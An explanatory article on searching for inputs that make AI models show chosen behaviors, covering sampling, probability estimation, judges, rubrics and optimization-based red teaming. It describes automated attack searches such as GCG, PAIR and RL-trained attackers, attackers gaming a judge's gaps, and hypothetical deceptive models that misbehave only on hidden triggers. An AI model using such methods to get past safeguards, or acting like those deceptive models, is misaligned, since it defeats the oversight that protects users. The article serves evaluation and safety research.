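# Finding inputs that make an AI model show a chosen behavior: search, sampling and probability estimation

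## The inverse question and its three possible answers

Behavior elicitation is the search for inputs that lead an AI model to do a specified thing, such as giving instructions for a poison, inventing a court case or deleting a file without permission. Developers and outside testers do it mostly before a model's release, to learn what could go wrong once the public has it. Running a model on a prompt to get a response is easy. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls this the forward problem. The backward problem starts from a response, or a description of one, and looks for prompts that would produce it. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, which is far too many to try.

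The *target model* is the model under investigation, and the *target behavior* is the property sought in its output. A *judge* decides whether an output has that property. It may be a simple rule, a classifier or a second language model. A *hit* is an input or transcript that the judge counts as showing the behavior.

A tester who asks "What makes the model do this?" may want one input that produces the behavior, a representative sample of the inputs that produce it in use, or the probability that it occurs at all. One working input provides neither a representative sample nor the probability, and a tester may know the probability without having found any input that works.

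### Bayes' rule for inputs

One equation connects these results:

p(x | behavior) = p(x) × p(behavior | x) / p(behavior)

Here p(x), called the *prior*, is the probability that the model receives the input x. The probabilities of all possible inputs make up the *input distribution*. Someone has to choose which distribution to use, because ordinary chat users and determined attackers send different kinds of input.

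The next factor, p(behavior | x), is the probability that the target model shows the behavior when it receives x. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the *elicitation probability* of the input. It is often strictly between 0 and 1 because language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt a thousand times and then respond differently. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one response to each and always picked its most likely token. When 10,000 responses were randomly sampled for each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

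The denominator, p(behavior), is the overall chance that an input drawn from the distribution leads to the behavior. It is the sum of p(x) × p(behavior | x) over every possible input x. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability that x was the input given that the behavior occurred. Sampling from the posterior means drawing each input with a probability equal to its share of the behavior's occurrences.

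The rule also works for whole transcripts. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the distribution of transcripts that a model produces and uses the judge to mark each one as a hit or not. The posterior is the original distribution with the non-hits removed and the rest scaled up to sum to one.

Prompt optimizers tend to produce gibberish, which Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, attribute to ignoring the prior. A score that contains only p(behavior | x) doesn't favor text that a person would write.

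### A worked example

Suppose inputs come in three kinds. Kind A is everyday requests, kind B is requests on an awkward topic, and kind C is an odd string of characters that almost nobody types. The behavior rate for each kind is the probability that the model shows the chosen behavior when given an input of that kind.

| Kind of input | Share of inputs | Behavior rate | Share × rate | Share of occurrences |
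|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | about 9% |
| B | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | about 87% |
| C | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 4% |
| All | 1 (rounded) | | about 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |

The products add up to p(behavior), a little over one in a hundred thousand. Dividing each product by that total gives the posterior in the last column.

An optimizer that looks for the highest behavior rate returns C, which triggers the behavior half the time, far more often than any other input. But C accounts for only 4% of occurrences in ordinary use, so it is a poor guide to how the behavior usually arises there. Patching the model against C alone would reduce the total from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.10 × 10⁻⁵, whereas patching it against B would reduce the total to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. C may still be the more alarming discovery, because an attacker who learns the string can send it repeatedly, and C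 would account for nearly all occurrences under that attacker's input distribution.

Putting the prior back into the optimizer's score helps less than one might expect. With share × rate as the score, B ranks first in the table, but the table scores kinds of input and the optimizer scores single inputs. Suppose A and B each consist of a million different wordings, all equally common within their kind. Each wording of B then has a probability of 10⁻¹¹, while C, a single fixed string, has 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the optimizer chooses C again. The most probable single input can be untypical when there are many ways to say the typical thing.

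Something similar happens in real searches. A prompt can get a model to produce the words "over the lazy dog" by telling it to repeat them, or by giving the start of the sentence for the model to continue. Both work, but Li and colleagues point out that a search that only maximized success would reveal just one of these strategies.

A representative sample would show the split between A, B and C but not the total, p(behavior). If all three behavior rates were a thousand times lower, the posterior would be the same, but p(behavior) would drop to 1.15 × 10⁻⁸. The total doesn't determine the split either, because a model that misbehaves at a rate of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ on every input would have the same total.

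Engineers who test software-controlled machines drew similar distinctions before language models became a concern. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates finding any failure, called falsification, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability can accomplish all three tasks, because it finds failures along the way. This is true of methods that build their estimate from failures they have found, but not of methods that extrapolate to a probability without finding any, such as some of the methods Wu and Hilton developed in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Conversely, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*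 (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) observes that red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to expose its faults, shows where and how the model fails but not how probable the failure is under any independently chosen distribution of prompts.

### Small rates and the cost of plain sampling

Even a rate of one in a hundred thousand matters when a model receives many queries. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. (In a footnote, they treat this average as the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day, but that chance is about 63%, rising to 99.9% over a week.) At the same traffic, the behavior in the table would occur eleven or twelve times a day, with about ten of those from B, one from A, and one from C every other day.

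Tests before release are much smaller than that. Jones and colleagues say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries from the table's input distribution would have about a 1% chance of showing the behavior at least once.

The obvious remedy is to run more queries by drawing inputs from the input distribution, running the target model on each, and having the judge label the results. This plain sampling gives all three answers at once. Any hit is an example, the hits together are an exact sample from the posterior, and the fraction of runs that hit is an unbiased estimate of p(behavior). Plain sampling is therefore the baseline for every other method.

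The problem is the number of runs needed. If p is the probability of the behavior, n runs produce np hits on average, with a random scatter of about √(np). The relative standard error, meaning the typical error as a fraction of the true value, is therefore about 1/√(np). *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the equivalent formula for the number of runs, which is 1/(pδ²) for a relative error of δ. A 10% error therefore requires 100/p runs, which produce about a hundred hits. That is ten million runs for p = 10⁻⁵ and 8.7 million for the table's behavior, where about 87 of the hundred hits would come from B, nine from A and four from C.

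Ten million runs are feasible if the model is small and its answers are short. Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, stopping each response at 50 tokens. They chose 50 million so that a behavior with probability 10⁻⁵ would give about 500 hits, which keeps the relative standard error below 5%. Doing the same with a large model that writes long answers, and another large model to judge each one, would take far more compute. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study even lower probabilities, down to 10⁻⁹, where getting the error down to 10% would take a hundred billion runs.

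Most tests stop far short of these numbers, and for a rare behavior they usually end with no hits. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no hits in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so zero hits in n runs still gives a 95% upper bound on p of roughly 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that a drug trial did not observe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also raises the question of how thorough the methods of detection were, which applies just as well to AI models because the bound assumes that the judge would have caught a hit.

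The bound is also loose. In the worked example, a test of 10,000 runs has an 89% chance of finding nothing. If it does find nothing, its upper bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 26 times the true value. Wu and Hilton note that once the probability is well below 1/n, the estimate is almost always zero, so the test cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

OpenAI has taken plain sampling about as far as anyone has with a commercial model. Its method, deployment simulation, takes past conversations with an older model and has a new model write the next reply. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) also calculates how common a new, unanticipated misbehavior would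 have to be for an audit of about 700,000 real conversations to catch it. The threshold is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, assuming that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times and allowing for up to ten new types of misbehavior. The behavior in the table is rarer than that and would occur about eight times in 700,000 draws.

### Samplers, and how far they stray

Faster methods generate candidates without drawing them from the input distribution. A *sampler*, written q, is any procedure or trained model that generates candidate inputs or transcripts. *Optimization* changes an input step by step to raise a score and keeps the best input it finds. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) takes a random walk through the inputs. It accepts or rejects each step by a rule that makes the frequency of visits to each input match, in the long run, a chosen distribution such as the posterior. A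 *trained sampler* is a model that has learned to write suitable inputs directly, like the investigator models of Li and colleagues. If a sampler's probabilities are known, its hits can also be used to estimate p(behavior) by importance sampling, which reweights each hit to correct for the difference between the sampler's distribution and the input distribution.

A sampler's *hit rate* is the share of its output that shows the behavior. It is a weak test of quality. A program that prints C every time has a hit rate of 50%, against about 0.001% for plain sampling, and knows one trick. The better test is how closely the sampler's hits resemble the posterior, and the usual measure for that is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one distribution is from another. Write p_S for the posterior and q_S for the distribution of the sampler's hits. The divergence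 depends on which of them comes first:

Forward: KL(p_S ‖ q_S) = Σ p_S(x) log [p_S(x) / q_S(x)]

Reverse: KL(q_S ‖ p_S) = Σ q_S(x) log [q_S(x) / p_S(x)]

Both are zero if the distributions match and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over the posterior, so it penalizes a sampler that rarely produces the inputs that actually lead to the behavior. Reverse KL averages over the sampler's own hits, so it penalizes hits that would hardly ever occur in reality.

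Xun and colleagues give an example of unrealistic hits. They asked their small model what "get sandbagged" means and counted any response containing a certain swear word as a hit. True posterior samples were mostly passable explanations that included the word. One sampler, which pushed the model's internal activations toward swearing, produced strings of broken words and obscenities that also counted as hits.

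Forward and reverse KL can disagree sharply about which sampler is better. If each kind in the table is treated as a single input and logarithms are natural, a sampler whose hits are all C has a reverse KL of 3.1. One whose hits are all B has a reverse KL of only 0.14, which is close to perfect, although it misses 13% of occurrences. Forward KL is infinite for both because each gives zero probability to inputs that do occur. A sampler whose hits are split equally among A, B and C has a forward KL of 0.63 and a reverse KL of 0.81, so it scores worse on reverse KL than the sampler that finds only B.

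Forward KL is also harder to estimate than reverse KL. A tester can estimate reverse KL from the sampler's own hits, given p(behavior) and the probabilities that the model and the sampler assign to each hit. Forward KL also requires true samples from the posterior. The straightforward way to get those is plain sampling, which takes 1/p(behavior) runs per hit on average, a large number when the behavior is rare.

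## Defining the input distribution and the behavior

The posterior, p(behavior) and both KL divergences depend on which inputs the model is supposed to receive and which outputs count as the behavior. The tester chooses both before searching. Two testers who choose differently can both be correct even if one reports a rate hundreds of times higher than the other for the same model.

### Where the randomness lies

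Chance can enter through the input, through the output, or through both. Write S for the set of outputs that the judge counts as hits, and M(x) for the output that the model gives to x when it always picks its most likely next token. The symbol 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. There are then three different probabilities:

Random input, deterministic output: Σₓ p(x) × 1[M(x) ∈ S]

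Fixed input x₀, random output: Σ_{y ∈ S} p(y | x₀)

Both random: Σₓ p(x) × Σ_{y ∈ S} p(y | x)

The top line is the share of inputs on which the model misbehaves. The middle line is the elicitation probability of one input. The bottom line is p(behavior) in Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model answers only yes or no, and "yes" is the target behavior. It answers yes with probability 0.001 on 90% of inputs and with probability 0.6 on the other 10%. If the model always gives its more likely answer, it answers yes on 10% of inputs. If it samples its answer instead, the probability of a yes is 0.001 or 0.6 for a fixed input, and 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 6.1%, for an input drawn at random. If the 0.6 were 0.4, the 6.1% would fall only to about 4.1%, but the share of inputs on which yes is the more likely answer would drop from 10% to zero.

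The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses random inputs and deterministic outputs. In its example, an engineering assistant turns a project description into a suggested action, and the goal is to estimate the probability that a detector flags the action. Angell and colleagues object that safety evaluations that concentrate on inputs ignore the randomness of outputs. Xun and colleagues built their benchmark on fixed prompts with random responses. A posterior over responses to one prompt shows what forms a misbehavior takes but not what triggers it. To find the triggers, Xun and colleagues suggest having a language model simulate the users, so that prompts and responses together form one distribution over transcripts.

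Li and colleagues use two of these versions in one paper. When they want an exact string, they maximize its probability given the prompt. When they describe the behavior in words, they score only the response the target gives when it always picks its most likely token, so a prompt that produces the behavior 40% of the time in ordinary use can count as a complete failure.

Jones and colleagues forecast a different quantity, the highest risk among a set of queries. This maximum tends to grow with the number of queries, whereas p(behavior) stays the same. *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* contrasts their approach, which draws a different query each time, with its own repeated runs of the same prompts.

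The joint version is mathematically a special case of random inputs with deterministic outputs. A program that samples text uses a string of random numbers, u, to choose the tokens, so the output is a deterministic function of the pair (x, u). A method built for deterministic outputs can therefore treat the pair as its input. However, a search over pairs may return a harmless prompt with a one-in-a-million u, which no user could reproduce on purpose.

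Sampling settings are also part of the definition. Temperature, which controls how often a model picks tokens other than the most likely ones, changes every p(y | x). Xun and colleagues used a temperature of 1 with their 50-token limit. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), which scores models for eight behaviors, used a temperature of 0.6 and allowed 1,024 tokens. A 50-token limit would miss most cases of a behavior that usually appears late in a long answer.

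### Choosing the inputs

The simplest input distribution draws each token independently from a fixed table of frequencies. The probability of a prompt is then the product of its tokens' frequencies, and replacing one token multiplies it by the ratio of the new token's frequency to the old one's. But this distribution ignores word order, and nearly all of its samples are gibberish. If each word is one token, "How do I reset my password" has the same probability as each of the 719 other orderings of its six words.

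A language model's own text distribution fixes the word order. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole prompt, which a tester can compute exactly in one pass. Li and colleagues use the target model itself in this way. They train an investigator, a model that writes prompts x for a desired response y, to maximize

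expected log p(y | x) + β₁ × (entropy of the prompts) + β₂ × (expected log p(x))

where entropy measures how varied the prompts are and the last term rewards fluent text. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the optimal investigator samples from the posterior, with the target's text distribution as the prior. This prior still isn't a record of what people type. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so any particular long document has a minute probability, although users paste long documents into chatbots all the time.

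Logged conversations supply real prompts, including their typing errors. WildChat, the best-known public collection, contains a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. A log lists prompts but doesn't provide a formula for their probabilities. Sampling from the log gives each of its N prompts probability 1/N and every other prompt probability zero, so it provides no useful p(x) for a new prompt that a sampler writes. Logs also record how people wrote to an older model.

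Researchers usually narrow the logs further. Xun and colleagues drew their 20 prompts from opening messages of 10 to 100 characters that are labeled as English in WildChat. Even among these prompts, the probability that their small model mentioned ChatGPT varied widely. It was 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ for a request for a wrestling storyline and 3.7 × 10⁻³, about 360 times higher, for a question about using AI to make a video of oneself giving a speech. Eight of the 20 prompts produced too few mentions for an accurate estimate.

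A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person. It can write any number of new prompts and carry on a conversation by replying to the target's answers. If its weights are available, the tester can compute the probability of each prompt. However, the simulated user may not resemble real users.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban et al., 2026) compares 24 user simulators with real WildChat users on coding and writing tasks. A language model described each user's behavior under six headings, such as how users make requests and how they respond to answers. The researchers grouped the descriptions into 500 clusters and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, to compare how often real and simulated users fell into each. Two matched groups of real users differed by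 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246 on coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 on writing (UserLM-8b, which its developers had trained on WildChat).

Larger models weren't reliably better at simulating users, but combining simulators with complementary behavior reduced the gap between simulated and real users. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users because the texts shared vocabulary and subject matter. A tester who checks a simulator by reading its prompts could overestimate its realism for the same reason.

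For rare behaviors, which users a simulator omits can matter more than the overall difference between simulated and real inputs. In the earlier worked example, everyday requests (kind A) made up 99% of inputs, and an awkward topic (kind B) caused most of the misbehavior. A simulator that produces only kind A has a reverse KL of just 0.01 from the real inputs, but the behavior rate measured with it is 10⁻⁶, when the true rate is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵.

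### Distributions wide enough for every input

No log or simulator covers every input a model will receive after release. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A distribution based on conversations logged in 2026 would give almost no weight to inputs that suggest the year is 2032.

One proposal is to make the distribution wide enough to give some weight to every input that could occur in deployment. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training inputs, which in the extreme leads to a uniform distribution over all inputs. It also suggests defining the distribution by a red team's procedure for writing attacks, since that procedure turns random choices into inputs. One can then ask how likely the procedure is to produce a successful attack, even if it never has.

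A short inequality shows what a wide distribution can guarantee. Let D be the wide distribution and p the unknown deployment distribution, and suppose that D(x) ≥ ε × p(x) for every input x. Then

p(behavior in deployment) ≤ p(behavior under D) / ε

If D gives every deployment input at least a thousandth of its real probability, ε is 10⁻³. To guarantee a deployment rate below one in a million, the rate under D must be below one in a billion. The uniform distribution is far too wide to give a useful bound. It gives any particular ten-token prompt a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, so if one such prompt makes up 1% of real traffic, ε is at most 10⁻⁴⁵.

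Because of this arithmetic, the proposal needs a very demanding definition of catastrophe. Most inputs under D are strange, and a model given strange inputs will sometimes make ordinary errors, such as inventing a court case. The rate of such errors under D would therefore be high, and dividing it by ε would not give a useful bound on their rate in deployment. The bound helps only for behavior that a useful model can avoid on practically every input, including very strange ones. Alignment Research Center defines a behavior as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life meets this definition, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian doesn't.

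The detector has to be just as strict. It needs a reasonable chance of catching every real catastrophe, and a useful model must almost never trigger it. If harmless but confusing actions trigger it more often than a deceptive model slips up during testing, the estimate can't distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't yet know how to build such a detector. It starts with a weaker, trusted model that gets extra time, questions the stronger model and may flag whatever it doesn't understand. Flagging on that basis works less well under a wide distribution, because strange inputs will often lead to strange outputs.

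Widening the distribution also doesn't guarantee that a red team will find an input that triggers the behavior. A deceptive model might show the behavior only when given something the team cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve later.

### Strings, patterns and rubrics

The narrowest way to define a behavior is as an exact string. This definition requires no judge, and the probability that the target model produces the string is the product of its token probabilities. But it excludes responses that differ by even one comma, and it counts a prompt that merely tells the model to repeat the string as a success.

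A regular expression, a formal pattern for matching text, covers more variants and still takes very little compute to check. Xun and colleagues used simple text rules like this for seven behaviors, which let them label a billion responses. The behaviors included using an em dash, using a Chinese character and repeating a word three or more times in a row. Each was a rough proxy for a broader fault. The pattern for chatbots' "it's not X, it's Y" habit also matches a plain correction such as "It's not a fish, it's a mammal", and it misses the phrase if a full stop replaces the comma. Mentioning ChatGPT, another of the behaviors, is reasonable when someone asks which AI tools to use.

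Most behaviors that worry developers have no fixed wording, so testers write a *rubric*, instructions that a judge model follows to label each response. One rubric from Li and colleagues includes the question of why veins appear blue and the false answer that deoxygenated blood makes them look blue. The judge decides whether the target model's response gives that answer.

Longer rubrics break the decision into parts. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses six yes/no questions worth one point each, including whether a normally trained assistant would have given the same answer and whether the answer differs from a base model's in substance or only in tone. *ASSERT* (2026) lists ten criteria for deception in conversation and counts a transcript as a violation if it breaks any criterion that applies, so adding a criterion can raise the reported rate but never lower it. Its test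 cases target only six of the criteria, but the judge scores all ten, so the judge can also catch violations that the tests didn't target.

### Binary and graded scores

Estimating the probability of a behavior requires a yes-or-no decision about each response. Many judges give a graded score instead, so the tester has to choose a cutoff. Anthropic's Bloom, a tool that automates behavioral tests, has a judge score each run from 1 to 10 and counts scores of 7 or more as hits. Moving the cutoff to 6 or 8 could change the reported rate without any change in the model.

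Averaging the grades avoids the cutoff but doesn't produce a probability. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, a response scores 1.0 for a strong match, 0.5 for a partial match, 0.2 for a weak or ambiguous one and 0 for none. A mean of 0.2 could come from a model that gives a strong match in a fifth of its responses and no match in the rest, or from one whose responses are all weak or ambiguous matches.

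*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes yes/no checklists as easy to aggregate but coarse, and scales with several described levels as a middle ground. Coarseness is a serious problem for a search. If the behavior starts at a rate of 10⁻⁵, a search with a binary score needs about 100,000 tries on average to get its first hit, and every try before that scores zero. A graded score can favor a near miss over a response that is nowhere close. Li and colleagues use the probability that the judge model assigns to the target answer as a graded score. It measures the judge's confidence about one response, so a value of 0.3 doesn't mean that the behavior occurs 30% of the time.

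Xun and colleagues gave the methods in their benchmark only binary labels. They argue that most behaviors are binary in practice, since an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't, and that graded signals need careful design for each behavior. A poorly designed score can steer the search toward the wrong inputs. For example, if a score for dangerous medical advice gives partial credit for naming a drug, the search will drift toward ordinary questions about dosage. A sensible compromise is to search with a graded score and report rates with a binary one.

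### WeirdChat and the gaps in a rubric

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection of behaviors found by such searches. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, released it in July 2026. It contains over 175,000 annotated transcripts covering more than 1,300 behavior patterns in six open-weight models: Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. The searches targeted harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behavior, harmful or illegal advice, misinformation and false accounts of the model's own actions.

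Every pattern starts from a single user prompt. Some patterns are fairly harmless, like making up a name for the user. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat. Inkling answered a question about cleaning grout and then made a sexual advance. In the most serious cases, models encouraged users to harm themselves.

Chowdhury and colleagues used two methods to search for prompts that elicit a chosen behavior. The white-box method, which had access to the model's internals, evolved prompts step by step. The black-box method needed only the model's responses, and it generated and tested a great many prompts. For both methods, Gemma 4 31B judged the responses using a rubric of yes/no questions. Gemma 4 31B was also one of the six target models, so a fault it failed to recognize as a judge could go undetected in its own responses.

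Because of a gap in the first version of the self-harm rubric, the judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation, although this is ordinary first aid for a sprain. Such a mistake might be too rare to notice in a random sample of conversations, but a search makes it common. Models seldom recommend real self-harm but readily recommend ice, so a search that is rewarded when the judge flags a response will find one much sooner by asking about swollen ankles. Chowdhury and colleagues report that automated searches often exploit gaps like this, especially when the behavior is hard to elicit.

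A rubric can therefore pass a check on ordinary transcripts and still fail in a search. Chowdhury and colleagues checked theirs on transcripts from the search itself. In each round, a person marked whether each transcript really showed the behavior. Where the judge disagreed, a language-model agent rewrote the rubric to match the human labels, and the rounds continued until the judge and the person agreed consistently. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* tries to close gaps in advance by instructing the judge to score the stance a response takes and ignore surface wording. Either method could still leave gaps that no search has reached yet.

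Revising a rubric also changes the behavior being measured, so hits collected under the old version need to be judged again. If the responses were saved, this requires no new sampling. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, a stronger second judge rescored the saved responses.

After the search, Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behavior occurs. New responses are needed because the search picks out a prompt when one of its responses shows the behavior, and that response may have been a fluke. The estimated rates range from about 1% to nearly 100%. They are elicitation probabilities for prompts the search selected, so they don't indicate how often users encounter these behaviors. A language model also ranked the entries by how surprising or dangerous they were.

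Xun and colleagues applied two of the WeirdChat rubrics to responses to a WildChat user's question about how to excel in life without being genetically gifted. The question had not been selected by a search. Their small model directly encouraged suicide in about 2.2 of every 10,000 responses and falsely claimed to have a body in about 8.6 of every 10,000.

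## Searching by optimization

Optimization gives every input x a score s(x) and looks for the input with the highest score. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, state the problem in a general form. A utility function U assigns a number to each output y, and the goal is the prompt x that maximizes

J(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) × U(y)

If U is 1 for hits and 0 for all other outputs, J(x) is the elicitation probability of x. The input distribution p(x) doesn't appear in the formula.

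### Three ways to climb

Training can improve a neural network's weights through many tiny adjustments because the weights are continuous numbers, but text can't be changed this way because each token is either replaced or left alone.

Gradient-guided token replacement gets around this with an approximation. A language model converts each token into a vector, and one backward pass through the model computes how the score would respond to a small change in each vector. The algorithm uses this to predict which replacements would raise the score. Replacing a token is a large change, so the predictions are rough, and the algorithm uses them only to choose a shortlist. It then runs the model on the shortlisted prompts, keeps the best one and repeats. The standard version is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It needs access to the model's weights, and it tends to produce strings that no person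 would write.

Evolutionary search needs only the model's responses. It keeps a pool of prompts, makes variants of them, scores the variants and carries the best into the next round. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) describes several related methods. GPTFuzz mutates a set of seed prompts, Rainbow Teaming looks for effective prompts that differ from one another, and PAIR has a language model revise a prompt after reading the target's responses. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that an attacking model that revised its prompt after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

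Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write the prompts. In the simplest setup, used in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model writes many prompts and a classifier picks out the target's bad responses. Reinforcement learning then makes the writer more likely to produce prompts like those that scored above average. If q(x) is the probability that the writer produces x, and s(x) is the score of x, training tries to maximize the average score, Σ q(x) s(x). This average is highest when the writer produces only top-scoring inputs, regardless of how many different ones it produces. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that with a yes-or-no score, a writer that repeats one hit forever does exactly as well as one that produces every possible hit.

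### Optimizing a latent posterior

GCG calls the target model many times at every step. Baker and colleagues designed a method, Posterior Prefix Tuning, that never calls it during the search. The method relies on a theory that a language model's predictions are a mixture of simpler, hidden sources of text, and that the prompt determines how much weight each source gets. These weights form the *latent posterior*, a distribution over sources given a prompt. This differs from the posterior in Bayes' rule for inputs, which is a distribution over prompts given a behavior.

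Suppose a model has learned from sequences of ones and zeros, each generated by one of two equally common coins. The first coin gives a one 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. With no prompt, the model predicts a one with probability 50%. After the prompt 111, the first coin is 729 times as likely as the second (0.9³ against 0.1³), and the probability of another one rises to about 90%. Anyone who knows the coins' probabilities can work out without running the model that 111 is a good prompt for getting ones.

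Posterior Prefix Tuning does the same when the sources are unknown:

1. The target generates 5,000 sequences of 2,000 tokens each, without a prompt. The token statistics of each sequence describe one source.
2. The search represents the prompt by a set of adjustable token probabilities. It weights each source by the chance that the source would produce such a prompt, and computes the weighted average of the sources' utilities.
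3. It adjusts the token probabilities to raise that average, then converts the result into an actual prompt.

The same 5,000 sources work for any utility function, so searching for a second behavior costs very little.

Baker and colleagues tested the method on small transformers with a vocabulary of two tokens, using prompts of 6 or 50 tokens and continuations of four. In one test, the goal was for each token in the continuation to repeat the previous one 90% of the time. The score was the continuation's average log probability under that goal (higher is better). On a transformer trained on sequences in which each token depends on the one before, the better variant of the method scored −0.53 with 50-token prompts, while GCG scored −1.72. But when the goal was balanced brackets, GCG's 50-token prompts worked 61% of the time, compared with about 2% for the new method's. On the transformer trained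 on independent coin flips, GCG did as well or better with 50-token prompts.

These tests are much simpler than searching for prompts to a chatbot. A two-token vocabulary allows only 64 six-token prompts, so a tester could try them all. Baker and colleagues also say that real transformers fit the theory loosely at best. If the method did scale up, the search would take less compute but would still return a single high-scoring prompt.

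### What a top score proves

A single confirmed hit proves that the behavior can occur and gives developers a case to reproduce. Optimization can find hits for behaviors that plain sampling would rarely show. In the worked example, plain sampling needs about 87,000 runs on average to get its first hit. Once an optimizer has found C, the odd string that works half the time, getting a hit with C takes two runs on average.

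Someone still has to read the response, because a high score may be the judge's mistake. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a prompt asking how to tell whether a cat is a good friend. The target model politely explained that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier serving as the judge rated this response 98.7% likely to be toxic.

A search that finds nothing proves much less than a successful one, since the behavior may have triggers that the search never reached. But even a successful search doesn't show how common the behavior is or what usually triggers it, as C illustrated.

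Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (December 2024) measured how little variety optimization can produce. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, they trained models to write prompts that would make GPT-4 Turbo violate safety policies. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded 96% of the time, but its prompts were nearly identical, with a diversity score of 0.02. A model without this training, given one example, succeeded 1% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.24. Their method first generated a varied list of goals, then rewarded the model for succeeding in a different style from its earlier attempts. It succeeded 79% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.14.

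Those success rates come from a general moderation classifier. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the responses met the specific goal on the list, success fell to 3% for their multi-step method and to zero for plain reinforcement learning. The models that wrote the prompts had mostly learned to trigger the classifier rather than meet the goals.

OpenAI's later system, GPT-Red, produces varied attacks by training against many defenders. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model and a group of defending models at the same time. They rewarded the attacker for valid attacks that worked, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it had to look for the weaknesses of each, and attacks that worked on one often failed on others. OpenAI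 used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models, and used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6.

Variety is useful for training defenses, but it doesn't make a set of hits representative. A writer rewarded only for success and variety might return A, B and C equally often, regardless of how common each is.

Another approach keeps the search close to realistic prompts. *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models* (Nöther, Singla and Radanović, 2025) starts from reference prompts and looks for the most harmful change to each one within a fixed distance. If the reference prompts come from real conversations, this can show which topics are vulnerable to such changes. However, it gives only one worst case for each prompt and doesn't measure how often users would encounter it.

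### Searching over categories of queries

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for descriptions of query categories instead of individual queries. They did the work in Anthropic's fellows program and published a summary in March 2026. A category might read "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Its score is the average over 16 queries sampled from it, so a single unusual string like C can't produce a high score unless the category generates that string regularly.

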